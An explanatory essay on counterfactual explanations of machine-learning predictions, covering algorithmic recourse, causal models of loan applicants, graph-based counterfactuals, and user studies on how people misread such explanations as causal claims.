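Chen and colleagues argue that distribution shift makes it unclear whether a prediction changed because the explainer found something relevant or because the input was unrealistic. Both can be true of the same deletion, because an unrealistic input doesn't make the measured effect wrong. A realistic counterfactual is still more useful to a chemist who wants a molecule to synthesise.

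Realistic counterfactuals can also make it harder to identify which part of the graph affected the prediction. If chloride and amino groups usually occur together, a realistic edit may remove both. If the predicted label then changes, the user can't tell whether the amino group alone was responsible without restoring the chloride and running the network again.

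## From a changed prediction to a changed outcome in the world

A counterfactual that correctly describes how a network's prediction changes can still be wrong about the outcome in the world, even if the changed input is realistic. For the storm-forecasting program described earlier, changing the barometer reading from low to high lowered the forecast from 0.73 to 0.17 but left the overall probability of a storm at 0.45. If the barometer reads low by itself and someone then moves the needle to high, the probability of a storm that day stays at 0.73, so the new forecast of 0.17 is less accurate than the original.

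People act on explanations of decisions about themselves. An applicant refused a loan may want to know which inputs would have changed the decision, how she could change them, and whether doing so would make her more likely to repay. Running the bank's model shows which inputs would change the decision. To choose an action, she also needs to know how her salary, savings and other features affect one another. To predict whether that action would make her more likely to repay, she needs to know what causes repayment, and those causes may not be among the model's inputs.

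### What a counterfactual explanation claims

*From What Ifs to Insights* defines a counterfactual as an if–then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" part, such as a new drug, and estimate the "then" part. A counterfactual explanation starts from a desired "then" part, such as an approved loan, and identifies an "if" part that would produce it. In recruitment, a causal researcher might ask whether race affects the chance of an interview. A rejected applicant might instead learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have selected her for an interview if her résumé had mentioned Python and AI.

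The usual search looks for the input $x'$ closest to the actual input $x$ that gets a different decision from the model $h$:

$$\min_{x'} \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

*From What Ifs to Insights* lists the relationship behind such an explanation as correlation. That fairly describes what the model learned from its training data, but the change in the input still causes the change in the prediction.

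Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017 with *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They described them as statements of how the world would have to be different for a desirable outcome to occur, but noted that they do not rely on knowledge of the world's causal structure. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) quote both remarks in *Algorithmic Recourse* and suggest calling the explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

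The modest claim has advantages, as a loan example from Karimi and colleagues can show. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches \$225,000. An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$25,000 scores \$200,000, so the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan with a balance of \$30,000.

Suppose she does have \$30,000 and the bank has recorded the wrong figure. The explanation then identifies the error that led the bank to deny her loan. She doesn't need a causal model, because correcting the record doesn't change her salary, and a mistaken causal model could only confuse matters. An auditor checking whether the model uses gender directly doesn't need one either. If changing only the recorded gender changes the decision, the model does use it directly, whatever else gender affects in the applicant's life. Problems arise when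 someone treats the changed input as a plan of action.

### From an input to an action

According to the explanation, the applicant could also have got the loan with a salary of \$100,000, a third more than she earns. This assumes that her balance stays at \$25,000. In the example, however, people save 30% of their salary:

$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \cdot \text{salary} + U$$

The applicant's background term $U$ is \$2,500. A raise to \$85,000 would therefore increase her balance to \$28,000, and her score would be

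$$85{,}000 + 5 \cdot 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the score, so a raise of \$10,000, or 13.3%, is enough. Karimi and colleagues give this as 14%. If she raised her salary to \$100,000, as the explanation suggests, her score would exceed the threshold by 37,500.

In this example, the plain explanation only recommends more change than necessary, but it can also recommend a change that fails. In another of their examples, a farming team choosing where to plant rice wants a higher predicted yield. Suppose the model's score rises by 2 for every 100 metres of elevation and falls by 3 for every degree of cooling. A higher site looks better if temperature is held fixed. But the air is about one degree colder 100 metres further up, so moving there would lower the score by about 1.

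Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. They compute the result of each action by abduction, action and prediction, as in the example of the storm on a particular day. They also prove that changing just the features named in a plain explanation will, in general, produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

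They tried this on real credit data, with equations fitted by linear regression. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest approved input was the same application at age 38. Their method recommended applying a year later for \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, actions based on plain explanations required more total change than the method's recommendations, by an average of 39% with one type of model and 65% with another. Total change is the sum of the feature changes, each divided by that feature's range. It doesn't measure how hard a change is for a particular person, and nobody carried out the recommendations to test the fitted equations.

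What counts as an action also depends on what a feature means. If the applicant borrows \$2,500 from her family, she keeps saving. If she also gets a \$5,000 raise and saves \$1,500 of it, her balance rises by \$4,000 and she reaches the threshold. The loan *adds* to her balance, whereas $do(x)$ would replace the balance's equation and ignore the savings from her raise. She also can't directly set every feature that may change, such as a credit score, which can rise when someone's savings do.

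A single action may also change several features at once. Karimi and colleagues cite *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, for this objection. Finding a better-paid job raises a person's income but also affects her length of employment. Suppose a lender's model awards one point per \$1,000 of salary and five points per year in the current job, and an applicant is 10 points short. The suggested change would be to earn \$10,000 more. If she does that by leaving a job she has held for four years, she gains 10 points for salary but loses 20 for length of employment.

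### When the causal model is only partly known

The loan calculation depends on the 0.3 figure, and if the bank estimates it from data, a hidden common cause can distort it. Suppose that family wealth helps people get better-paid jobs and adds to their savings. People who earn \$10,000 more may have \$3,000 more in the bank, even though a \$10,000 raise adds only \$1,000. After the recommended raise, the applicant has a balance of \$26,000 and a score of \$215,000, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed a raise of about \$16,700. The bank's model calculates her score correctly, and the confounding is entirely in the equation for her savings.

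Even after ruling out hidden common causes, we can't guarantee the result for one person. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in general, if an action affects other features, guaranteeing that it will work requires knowing the true structural equations. The proof uses two models that match on all observations and experiments but differ on a counterfactual, like the two storm equations earlier, so more data would not help.

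They propose two ways to find actions that will probably work. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. The other estimates the average effect of the action on people who match the applicant on the features the action doesn't affect. In the bank example, the average person has saved 30% of her salary and would need to earn \$90,000. The applicant needs only \$85,000 if the extra \$2,500 in her account will still be there when she reapplies, for instance because she is unusually thrifty. If it was a gift she will have spent by then, \$90,000 is the better estimate.

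In a simulated loan data set with seven features, the researchers knew the true equations, so they could check the recommendations. For a logistic regression model, actions based on a single fitted linear causal model worked for only 19% of applicants. Averaging over equations raised this to 100%, and using average effects raised it to 94%. Both methods recommended more demanding actions, partly because they leave a safety margin. For a random forest classifier, actions based on the single linear model already worked for 94% of applicants, so the harm from wrong equations depends heavily on the classifier. In all these tests, the methods received the correct causal graph, and there were no hidden common causes.

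In *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) allow hidden common causes and compute the lowest and highest expected score that an action could lead to. Their method needs a known causal graph and features with a limited number of values. If salary and savings can each be low or high, a person's savings can respond to her salary in only four ways: low regardless, high regardless, high only with a high salary, or high only with a low one. The method considers every mixture of these four types of response that fits the data.

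For example, suppose 80% of people with a high salary have high savings, compared with 30% of people with a low salary. The bank approves applicants whose score from its model is above 0.5. The model gives 0.7 to applicants with a high salary and high savings, and 0.3 to those with a high salary and low savings. An applicant with a low salary and low savings is considering a better-paid job.

Without a hidden common cause, at least half of all people would have high savings only with a high salary, since that is the difference between 80% and 30%. All of them are among the 70% who would have low savings on a low salary. So at least $0.5/0.7 = 71\%$ of people in the applicant's position would have high savings on a high salary, and their expected score is between 0.59 and 0.70. But if hidden common causes are possible, people who now have a low salary and low savings may all belong to the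 type whose savings stay low. The expected score can then be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the data do not narrow this range.

With more features, knowing that some pairs have no common cause can narrow the bounds. But the number of response types grows very quickly. A feature with three causes has more than seven trillion response types if the feature and each cause can take three values.

A lower bound above 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that every such applicant would be approved, because it bounds only the average score. In the case without a hidden common cause, the bound is 0.59, yet up to 29% of such applicants could end up with low savings and a score of 0.3, so the bank would refuse them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest bounding the worst case instead. Here the worst-case bound would be 0.3, too low to guarantee the applicant approval.

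Asemota and Hooker (2024) point out in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* that a reliable causal graph usually can't be built for dozens or hundreds of features. They use records of the same people at two points in time and compare each proposed change with the most similar changes in the records. This helps exclude recommendations such as changing profession while also gaining years in one's current job. But it can't show what caused a change. For example, people whose salary and savings rose together may have moved to a region with better pay and cheaper housing. Asemota and Hooker warn that people who follow a recommendation may not get the results seen in the records.

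*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) describes DANCE, a method that enforces dependencies between features. Experts supply these dependencies, or an algorithm learns them from data. The paper treats them as constraints on what is plausible, not as a universally valid causal model, and the two can imply different results for the same action. In the storm data, a high reading usually comes with high pressure, so a plausible counterfactual would change both. Pushing the needle, however, would change the reading and leave the pressure as it was.

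### Improving the outcome and not only the decision

Even a perfect causal model of the features can lead to an action that changes the decision without changing the real outcome. Borrowing money from her family helps the applicant reach the bank's threshold, but it doesn't obviously make her more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes that recommendations should improve the real outcome as well as secure acceptance.

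In one of its simulations, an employer judges programmers partly by their degree and their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub activity indicates skill but doesn't cause it. In this and other settings where people could benefit from gaming the predictor, plain counterfactual explanations and causal recourse almost never improved the real outcome. ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which did make people suitable for the job. When every feature was a cause of the outcome, people couldn't game the predictor, and causal recourse also led to improvement.

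Gaming a feature can also destroy the signal that made it worth gaming. Suppose that half of all applicants are skilled, and that 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones have an active GitHub profile. An applicant with an active profile then has a 0.8 probability of being skilled. If every unskilled applicant without an active profile fakes one, 90% of all applicants will have active profiles, but only 40% will have one and be skilled. The probability falls to $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$. Once the employer refits the model, it will reject both the fakers and the skilled applicants with genuine profiles.

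*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* found such a risk for acceptance-focused recommendations in general. ICR's own recommendations were more robust when the model was refitted, but they required more effort, since earning a degree is harder than faking a profile. The method also requires knowledge of what causes the outcome, as well as how the features affect each other. A hidden common cause of degrees and job performance, such as family support, could make a degree look more useful than it is.

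### Graphs that respect a causal model

Explanations of graph predictions raise the same problem when a reader wants to change the actual graph. In *CLEAR*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) consider a model that predicts whether a research team will win a grant. The nodes are team members and the links are collaborations. For a rejected team, a counterfactual explanation might add links. But more collaboration would also change the team's culture, so adding links without changing the culture "violates the causality", even if culture has no influence on the grant.

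Ma and colleagues require the change from the original graph to the counterfactual to be consistent with the underlying SCM. This definition is incomplete unless it also specifies the intervention. If a team leader added links and somehow kept the culture fixed, she would be intervening on both, and the resulting graph would also be consistent with the SCM. The requirement excludes that graph only if she intervenes on the links alone.

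Since the true SCM is usually unknown, CLEAR tries to learn something close to it. An encoder compresses each graph into hidden factors $Z$, and a decoder turns these into a counterfactual graph $G^{CF}$ for the desired label $Y^*$. An additional observed variable $S$, such as a time index or a class label, helps to determine the hidden factors. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(G, G^{CF}) + \alpha\, \ell(f(G^{CF}), Y^*)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(Z \mid G, S, Y^*) \,\|\, P(Z \mid G, S, Y^*)\big)$$

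The first term keeps the counterfactual close to the original graph, the second rewards the desired prediction from the model $f$, and the third keeps the learned factors close to a chosen distribution. None of these terms directly rewards agreement with the SCM, and the first penalises the change in culture that the SCM requires.

CLEAR therefore relies on the hidden factors matching the background terms of the true SCM. Ma and colleagues assume that these factors are independent of each other once $S$ is known. A hidden common cause that $S$ doesn't capture would break this assumption. If new funding encouraged collaboration and improved morale, CLEAR could attribute funding's effect on culture to collaboration. Ma and colleagues describe their use of $S$ as an initial exploration, which seems right.

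For the paper in Cora that lost its link to node 4, respecting the SCM would mean changing the text as well, because an author who had no reason to cite a case-based paper would probably have written about something else, in different words. The network's prediction for that other paper isn't the effect of the link.

### Changing the background instead of the equations

All the interventions so far replace an equation, such as the one that makes the barometer follow the pressure. Backtracking counterfactuals leave every equation intact and change the background conditions that led to the result. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Stumpf and Quinzan, 2026) describes these counterfactuals using two copies of the same SCM, one for what happened and one for the alternative. A joint distribution over both sets of background terms, $P(U, U^*)$, connects the copies.

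The computation has three steps. Abduction infers the actual background terms $U$ and the alternative terms $U^*$ from what happened and from the alternative condition. Marginalisation averages over $U$, leaving a distribution for $U^*$. Prediction then puts $U^*$ into the original equations.

Suppose again that the barometer read low this morning and a storm came. Pushing the needle to high would have left the probability of that storm at 1, as before. A backtracking answer also depends on how closely the alternative day resembles the actual one. Suppose each background term keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a new random one. For the barometer to read high with its equation intact, either the pressure would have been high or the instrument would have been wrong. The probability of high pressure is then 0.83, and the probability of a storm is 0.28. If all the background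 terms took new random values, the probability of a storm would be 0.17, as on any day with a high reading.

These answers are compatible. The backtracking answer describes what else would have been different on a morning with a high reading, which may be what a person means by "if the barometer had read high". But it is dangerous as advice, because a sailor who saw the probability fall from 1 to 0.28 might conclude that the reading affects storms.

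The same ambiguity arises inside a neural network. In the earlier network with $h_1 = 2x$, $h_2 = x$ and the output $h_1 + 3h_2$, patching $h_1$ to 8 raised the output from 5 to 11. A backtracking counterfactual instead changes the input so that $h_1$ equals 8. Only $x = 4$ does this, and the output is then 20.

The rise of 15 matches the confounded regression's prediction because backtracking changes the common cause along with the unit. The figure would mislead someone asking about the unit's effect, but it may be more useful than the patched result for understanding how the network behaves when that unit is highly active.

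Stumpf and Quinzan trained a GNN to answer backtracking questions from observational data without a causal graph. When they trained it on pairs of actual and alternative cases from the same SCM as the test cases, its error was 1.6 to 7 times lower than that of methods given the true graph and the same pairs. Such pairs are easy to generate from a simulated SCM, but nobody can observe the alternative case for a real loan applicant, so the pairs have to come from an assumed model of her circumstances.

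## How people read counterfactual explanations and what to warn them of

A refused loan applicant usually gets a one-sentence explanation, such as that she would have got the loan with a salary of \$100,000. She has to decide for herself whether the sentence describes the bank's program or her own prospects. Psychologists have found that counterfactuals make people more likely to draw causal conclusions. In an example from *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), people who hear that a student would have got high marks with extra time become more likely to think that the lack of time caused the low marks.

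People choose different events when they look for a cause and when they imagine how things could have gone differently. After a crash involving a drunk driver, they tend to name the driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the crash could have been avoided, they often think of the victim taking another route home. An algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input can easily return a change that would alter the prediction but that people wouldn't call its cause.

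Researchers rarely test how users understand counterfactual explanations for AI. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on these explanations, fewer than 20% of which included any such test.

### Advice for a friend who wants a raise

The most direct evidence that these explanations change beliefs about the world comes from Tešić and Hahn's *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022). They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group read only that various factors are related to salary. The prediction group read about an AI system that uses these factors and predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at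 least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Of the nine factors, some plausibly affect salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are probably irrelevant, such as the office plant, or are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected employees with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation, and the recommendation is meant to measure belief in a cause.

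A second experiment repeated the comparison with 271 people and showed half of them a warning. The next table gives the p-values for participants who saw no warning. In every comparison with a p-value below 0.05, the group named first gave higher ratings.

| Groups compared | Expectation, first experiment | Expectation, second experiment | Recommendation, first experiment | Recommendation, second experiment |
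|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| Explanation and prediction | 0.36 | 0.31 | <0.001 | 0.02 |
| Explanation and control | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

(These figures follow the article's appendix. Its main text gives the 0.02 for prediction and control instead.)

In both experiments, the counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend a factor without clearly changing how well they thought it predicted salary. This supports Tešić and Hahn's conclusion that readers took the explanations as evidence about causes. In the first experiment, the effect was clear for the seven less plausible factors taken together, but not significant for education and sector, which people already recommended strongly. Ratings for the office plant stayed low in every group, so most participants still didn't think one would get Tom a raise.

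Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small, with $\eta^2 = 0.03$. This means that group membership accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings, or strictly in their ranks. They show the group averages only in graphs. For the test they used, which gives a statistic $H$ for $k$ groups and $n$ observations, a standard formula is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k}$$

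With their $H$ of 27 for recommendations, this gives 0.03 if $n$ is 837, the number of ratings, and 0.28 if $n$ is 93, the number of people. The test therefore seems to have treated nine answers from one person as nine independent observations. That makes the p-values too small if some people rate everything generously. But the test also counts the large differences between factors as noise, which makes the p-values too large, so it is unclear whether they are too small or too large overall. By the same formula, the differences among all six groups in the second experiment have an $\eta^2$ of 0.026.

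The shift could also have come from extra information rather than from the counterfactual wording. The explanation group learned that each factor alone was enough to change the prediction, whereas the prediction group read that they did not know how important each factor was. A group that read "the system gives a lot of weight to office plants" would have helped to separate the two possible causes. Recommendations are also an imperfect measure of causal belief, since someone might suggest a cheap plant on the slim chance that it helps.

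### A note about correlation

The warning in the second experiment was a short note. For the explanation group, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations also describe correlations, not causes. Participants saw the note on a separate page and again before the questions.

The note lowered the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01), which were then no longer distinguishable from those of people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.63). The note did not detectably change how well participants thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.59), and a good warning should leave that judgment unchanged.

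Even with the note, the explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than the control group did. Reading about the AI system's prediction alone had also raised recommendations in this experiment, and a similar note did not detectably lower them in the prediction group (p = 0.39). So the note seems to have removed the additional effect of the explanations but not the effect of the prediction.

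Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for the note. They report that recommendations fell for almost all of the nine factors, but they don't test the factors separately. Ideally a warning would lower the rating for the office plant but not for an advanced degree, which may well raise Tom's salary. A warning that makes people doubt every factor equally would also make them doubt the ones that do affect salary. Participants also answered within minutes of reading the note, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

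Tešić and Hahn expect the explanations to have at least as much influence in domains that people know less about, because people there would probably see only a weak association between the factors and the outcome. In their experiments, the explanations consistently raised recommendations for factors that participants thought were only weakly related to salary, such as the office plant. Citation networks and molecules are unfamiliar to most people, so this expectation would be worth testing with subgraph explanations.

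### Ten readers of citation graphs

Liu and colleagues tested subgraph explanations directly, but on a much smaller scale. They recruited people who had used Google Scholar and presented the study as an evaluation of a search engine. After two practice cases, each person judged ten explanations of predictions for papers in Cora. The ten covered only five papers, each with one explanation that reproduced the original prediction well and one that reproduced it badly.

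For each case, participants saw the full graph, the explanation subgraph and two counterfactual subgraphs, one with high counterfactual relevance and one with low. Bar charts showed the predicted probability of each class. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how important the removed part was for the prediction on the explanation subgraph. Liu and colleagues excluded one person who gave the same answer to every question, which left ten people and 100 scores per question.

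Participants gave higher ratings to removals with high relevance than to removals with low relevance, whether or not the explanation was faithful (p < 0.01 in each test). Liu and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept a high-relevance removal as "the cause". But participants rated whether the part was "an important factor", not whether it was the only one. A removal with high relevance usually changes the bar chart more, so they were right to rate it as more important for that subgraph. Asking them what would happen after the same deletion from the full graph, where the effect can be much smaller, would have revealed a mistake.

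The 100 scores also contain less information than 100 independent ones. If the ten preferences of one person have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, 100 of them are worth

$$\frac{100}{1 + 9 \cdot 0.3} \approx 27$$

independent preferences. The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption, and the repeated use of five papers could reduce the number further. A preference for the larger change would be unsurprising, and it may well hold up in a larger study. But ten people and five papers are too few to estimate how strong it is among users in general.

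Participants were also much less willing to accept the probabilities from an unfaithful explanation, which suggests that they compared the explanation subgraph with the full graph when they could see the predictions for both. An interface that shows only the subgraph would prevent this comparison.

### Explanations that seem helpful

People are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. Celar and Byrne compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which had the same content but used "because". One app in their study judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Its counterfactual explanation might be that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach, and its causal explanation that he was under the limit because he drank on a full one. A second app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, a subject few participants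 knew much about.

In the first of four experiments, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new ones. They rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal explanations, but the counterfactuals did not make their predictions more accurate. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and the counterfactuals improved their accuracy. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on the task, and helpfulness ratings can't replace a test on that task.

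In the other two experiments, the apps made incorrect decisions. Celar and Byrne found that people were then less accurate about alcohol than about chemicals, the reverse of the result for correct apps. This happened even in the experiment where participants only had to predict what the app would decide, probably because they relied partly on what they knew about alcohol and not only on what they had seen the app do. If so, people can confuse the model with the world in two ways, by using beliefs about the world to predict a model and by using explanations of a model to learn about the world.

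These experiments involved 731 people in total, but they can't show whether counterfactuals create false causal beliefs. Drinking on an empty stomach does affect blood alcohol, so a causal reading of that explanation would be correct.

A 2026 laboratory study, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, avoided such prior beliefs by using features with no meaning. It gave 64 students ten data points with features labelled A to E and a yes-or-no outcome F. The students had half an hour to generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One version of the interface kept the settings fixed, another varied them at random, and a third let the students choose which features could change. Measured understanding didn't differ between the versions, but students with the fixed settings reported the best understanding. Those who controlled the settings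 found the task the most demanding and frustrating. Since everyone received counterfactuals, the study doesn't show how much the counterfactuals helped.

The students had to find out which features affect the outcome in the *data*, but the explanations described a model trained on that data. Kölmel and colleagues had generated the data so that A, B and C determined the outcome and no hidden common cause interfered. In that setting, learning about the data from the model is fairly safe. A student who did the same with real loan records could easily draw wrong conclusions.

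Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that explanations of predictions changed how people weighted information and how they thought the features mattered, which also affected their decisions in related areas. In the first study, laypeople played an investment game, and in the second, property experts estimated listing prices for real apartments in Germany. Some participants saw predictions with explanations of how the features contributed, while others saw predictions alone or no predictions. People adjusted their views more readily when an explanation agreed with what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and accumulate. These explanations were not counterfactuals, so the influence on beliefs is probably not specific to one format.

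### What an applicant assumes about the bank's program

Even a reader who thinks only about the program has to assume a lot. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes an applicant with an income of \$50,000 and \$4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to \$14,000. She plans to increase her income and save \$5,000 a year, so she will be two years older and earning more when she reapplies. But the explanation covers only an application identical to her first except for the balance.

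*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* identifies three assumptions behind such plans. Let $f$ be the program's score, $t$ the threshold for approval, $x_0$ the original application and $x_C$ the counterfactual one. The first assumption is monotonicity, which means that going further in the recommended direction doesn't undo the approval. The second is stability of the counterfactual. It requires limits $l$ and $u$ on each feature, one below and one above its value in $x_C$, such that the bank approves every application between them:

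$$f(x) \geq t \quad \text{for all } l < x < u$$

The third is stability around the input, which means that the same change also works for similar applicants. It requires limits around $x_0$ such that

$$f(x) < t \leq f\big(x + (x_C - x_0)\big) \quad \text{for all } l < x < u$$

The usual search for the *nearest* counterfactual can give an unstable one, as the earlier bank shows. It adds the salary to five times the balance and requires \$225,000. An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 reaches exactly \$225,000 with a balance of \$30,000, so the bank refuses her if her salary then falls by one dollar. If her target is instead \$31,000, an increase of \$6,000, she has some room. The bank will approve her as long as her salary stays above \$72,500 and her balance above \$30,500. The same increase would also work for a refused applicant with a salary of \$78,000 and a balance of \$26,000.

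According to a theorem in the paper, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the program behaves. Either kind makes it informative in the paper's technical sense, but the limits may be too narrow to be of practical use. The paper therefore proposes that providers check these conditions and publish the results with each explanation on an "explanation card".

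The sample card is for a small decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as she has more than that amount and doesn't open a checking account. Her housing doesn't matter, but a new job or another dependant could change the decision. Similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same advice.

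This is much more useful than a general warning, because the applicant learns which changes to avoid. She still can't learn from the card whether saving the money will lead to one of those changes, because that would require a causal model of her life. The card also doesn't predict whether she will repay the loan. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether cards reduce misreadings.

Explanation cards are designed for tables of features, but the conditions also make sense for graphs. Monotonicity fails in the earlier example with contributions of 2, 1, 4 and −4, because a second deletion can undo the label change. A user should therefore not assume that deleting more neighbours will preserve the new label.

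A second card is for doctors who use SHAP values. In its example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while 53-year-olds have values near zero. The doctor may infer that the program would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. This can be wrong even when the values rise steadily with age. Suppose a program's output is $a \cdot b$, $b$ averages 3, and this patient has $b = -1$. Raising $a$ by 1 lowers the patient's output by 1 but raises the Shapley value of $a$ by 1, because the Shapley value averages the effect of $a$ at the typical $b$ of 3 and at the patient's own $b$ of −1.

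To reveal such cases, the card shows how much the prediction changes when the program runs again with different ages for similar patients. If the results vary widely, the doctor knows the SHAP values are a poor guide to the effect of age.

The paper argues that cards could help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to clear and meaningful explanations. The provider has to find out which conclusions are safe to draw, because an applicant has no access to the program and can't do this herself.

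### A checklist for researchers

Researchers need a different kind of information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items to report whenever a study divides a prediction into contributions from features:

| Items | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The model and the exact output it explains, what counts as a feature, and the reference input used for comparison |
| 4–7 | What it means for a feature to be absent, how the method samples or combines inputs, which mathematical properties it has, and how accurate the approximation is |
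| 8–10 | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and known failures that may apply |

The survey proposes the list and excludes counterfactual explanations from its scope, but several items would still prevent confusion about subgraphs. The first would require Liu and colleagues to state whether a removal explains the prediction on the full graph or on the small one. Under the fourth, a researcher would report whether "removing" a neighbour means deleting it or setting its features to zero, because the two can have opposite effects.

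Causal misreading is one failure that a study might report under the last item. The survey gives three examples of causal claims from published work: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. The survey argues that no standard method supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for the third claim, and the example with $a \cdot b$ shows how the second can fail. It is too strict for the first, since anyone who can run the program can test whether changing an input changes its output. The checklist would be better if it included an item for researchers to state whether their causal claims are about the program or the world.

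### Warnings for a subgraph explanation

For someone who reads that deleting a citation changed a paper's predicted field, five warnings cover the main mistakes:

| Possible wording | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|
| "Removing this link changed the prediction. Other links may matter just as much." | Taking one cause for the only cause |
| "This result is for this paper and for deleting the link from the graph shown. It may not hold for other papers, for the full graph or for other ways of removing the link." | Applying the result to a run that nobody has tried |
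| "The graph without this link may be unlike the graphs the program learned from." | Treating the program's response to an unusual graph as its normal behaviour |
| "Papers with this link may have other things in common that explain their label." | Taking a pattern across many papers for the effect of the link |
| "A different prediction would not put the paper in a different field." | Taking a change in the program's output for a change in the world |

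The first three warnings don't mention confounders, because redundancy, the choice of removal and unusual inputs can all mislead a reader without a hidden common cause. The fourth is about confounding and belongs with summaries of many predictions. It could make a reader doubt a correct result if it appeared next to a single deletion.

None of these exact sentences has been tested on readers. The closest tested wording is Tešić and Hahn's note, which addresses the same mistakes as the last two warnings. It can't be copied unchanged because it describes the explanations as being about correlations, which is misleading for a deletion that does cause the change in the prediction. A better version would say that the deletion changed the program's output, but that this is not evidence about the paper's actual field. Whether that would work as well as the original note is unknown. The sentences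 on explanation cards, which resemble the second warning, are also untested.

Where a provider can run the relevant check, it should replace the general warning with the result. For the earlier network that takes the maximum, the provider could write, "Deleting A alone does not change the label, but deleting A and B does." There is some reason to expect readers to use this information, because people can take a backup cause into account when they know about it. In an experiment that Tešić and Hahn describe, people who learned that a runner had lost a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue blamed the painkiller less if the only alternative would have caused fatigue too.

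The provider can do the same for the second warning. For the first toy network, it could state that the deletion lowers the probability of "Theory" to 0.27 in the explanation subgraph but only to 0.67 in the full graph. These two numbers take no more space than the warning and are harder to misunderstand.

Researchers could test these wordings using a network whose behaviour they know completely. Readers would see an explanation, with or without a warning, then predict the network's output after several other deletions and judge whether certain changes would alter the paper's real field. The researchers should count both the false conclusions readers accept and the true ones they reject, because a warning could reduce false acceptances simply by making readers distrust everything.
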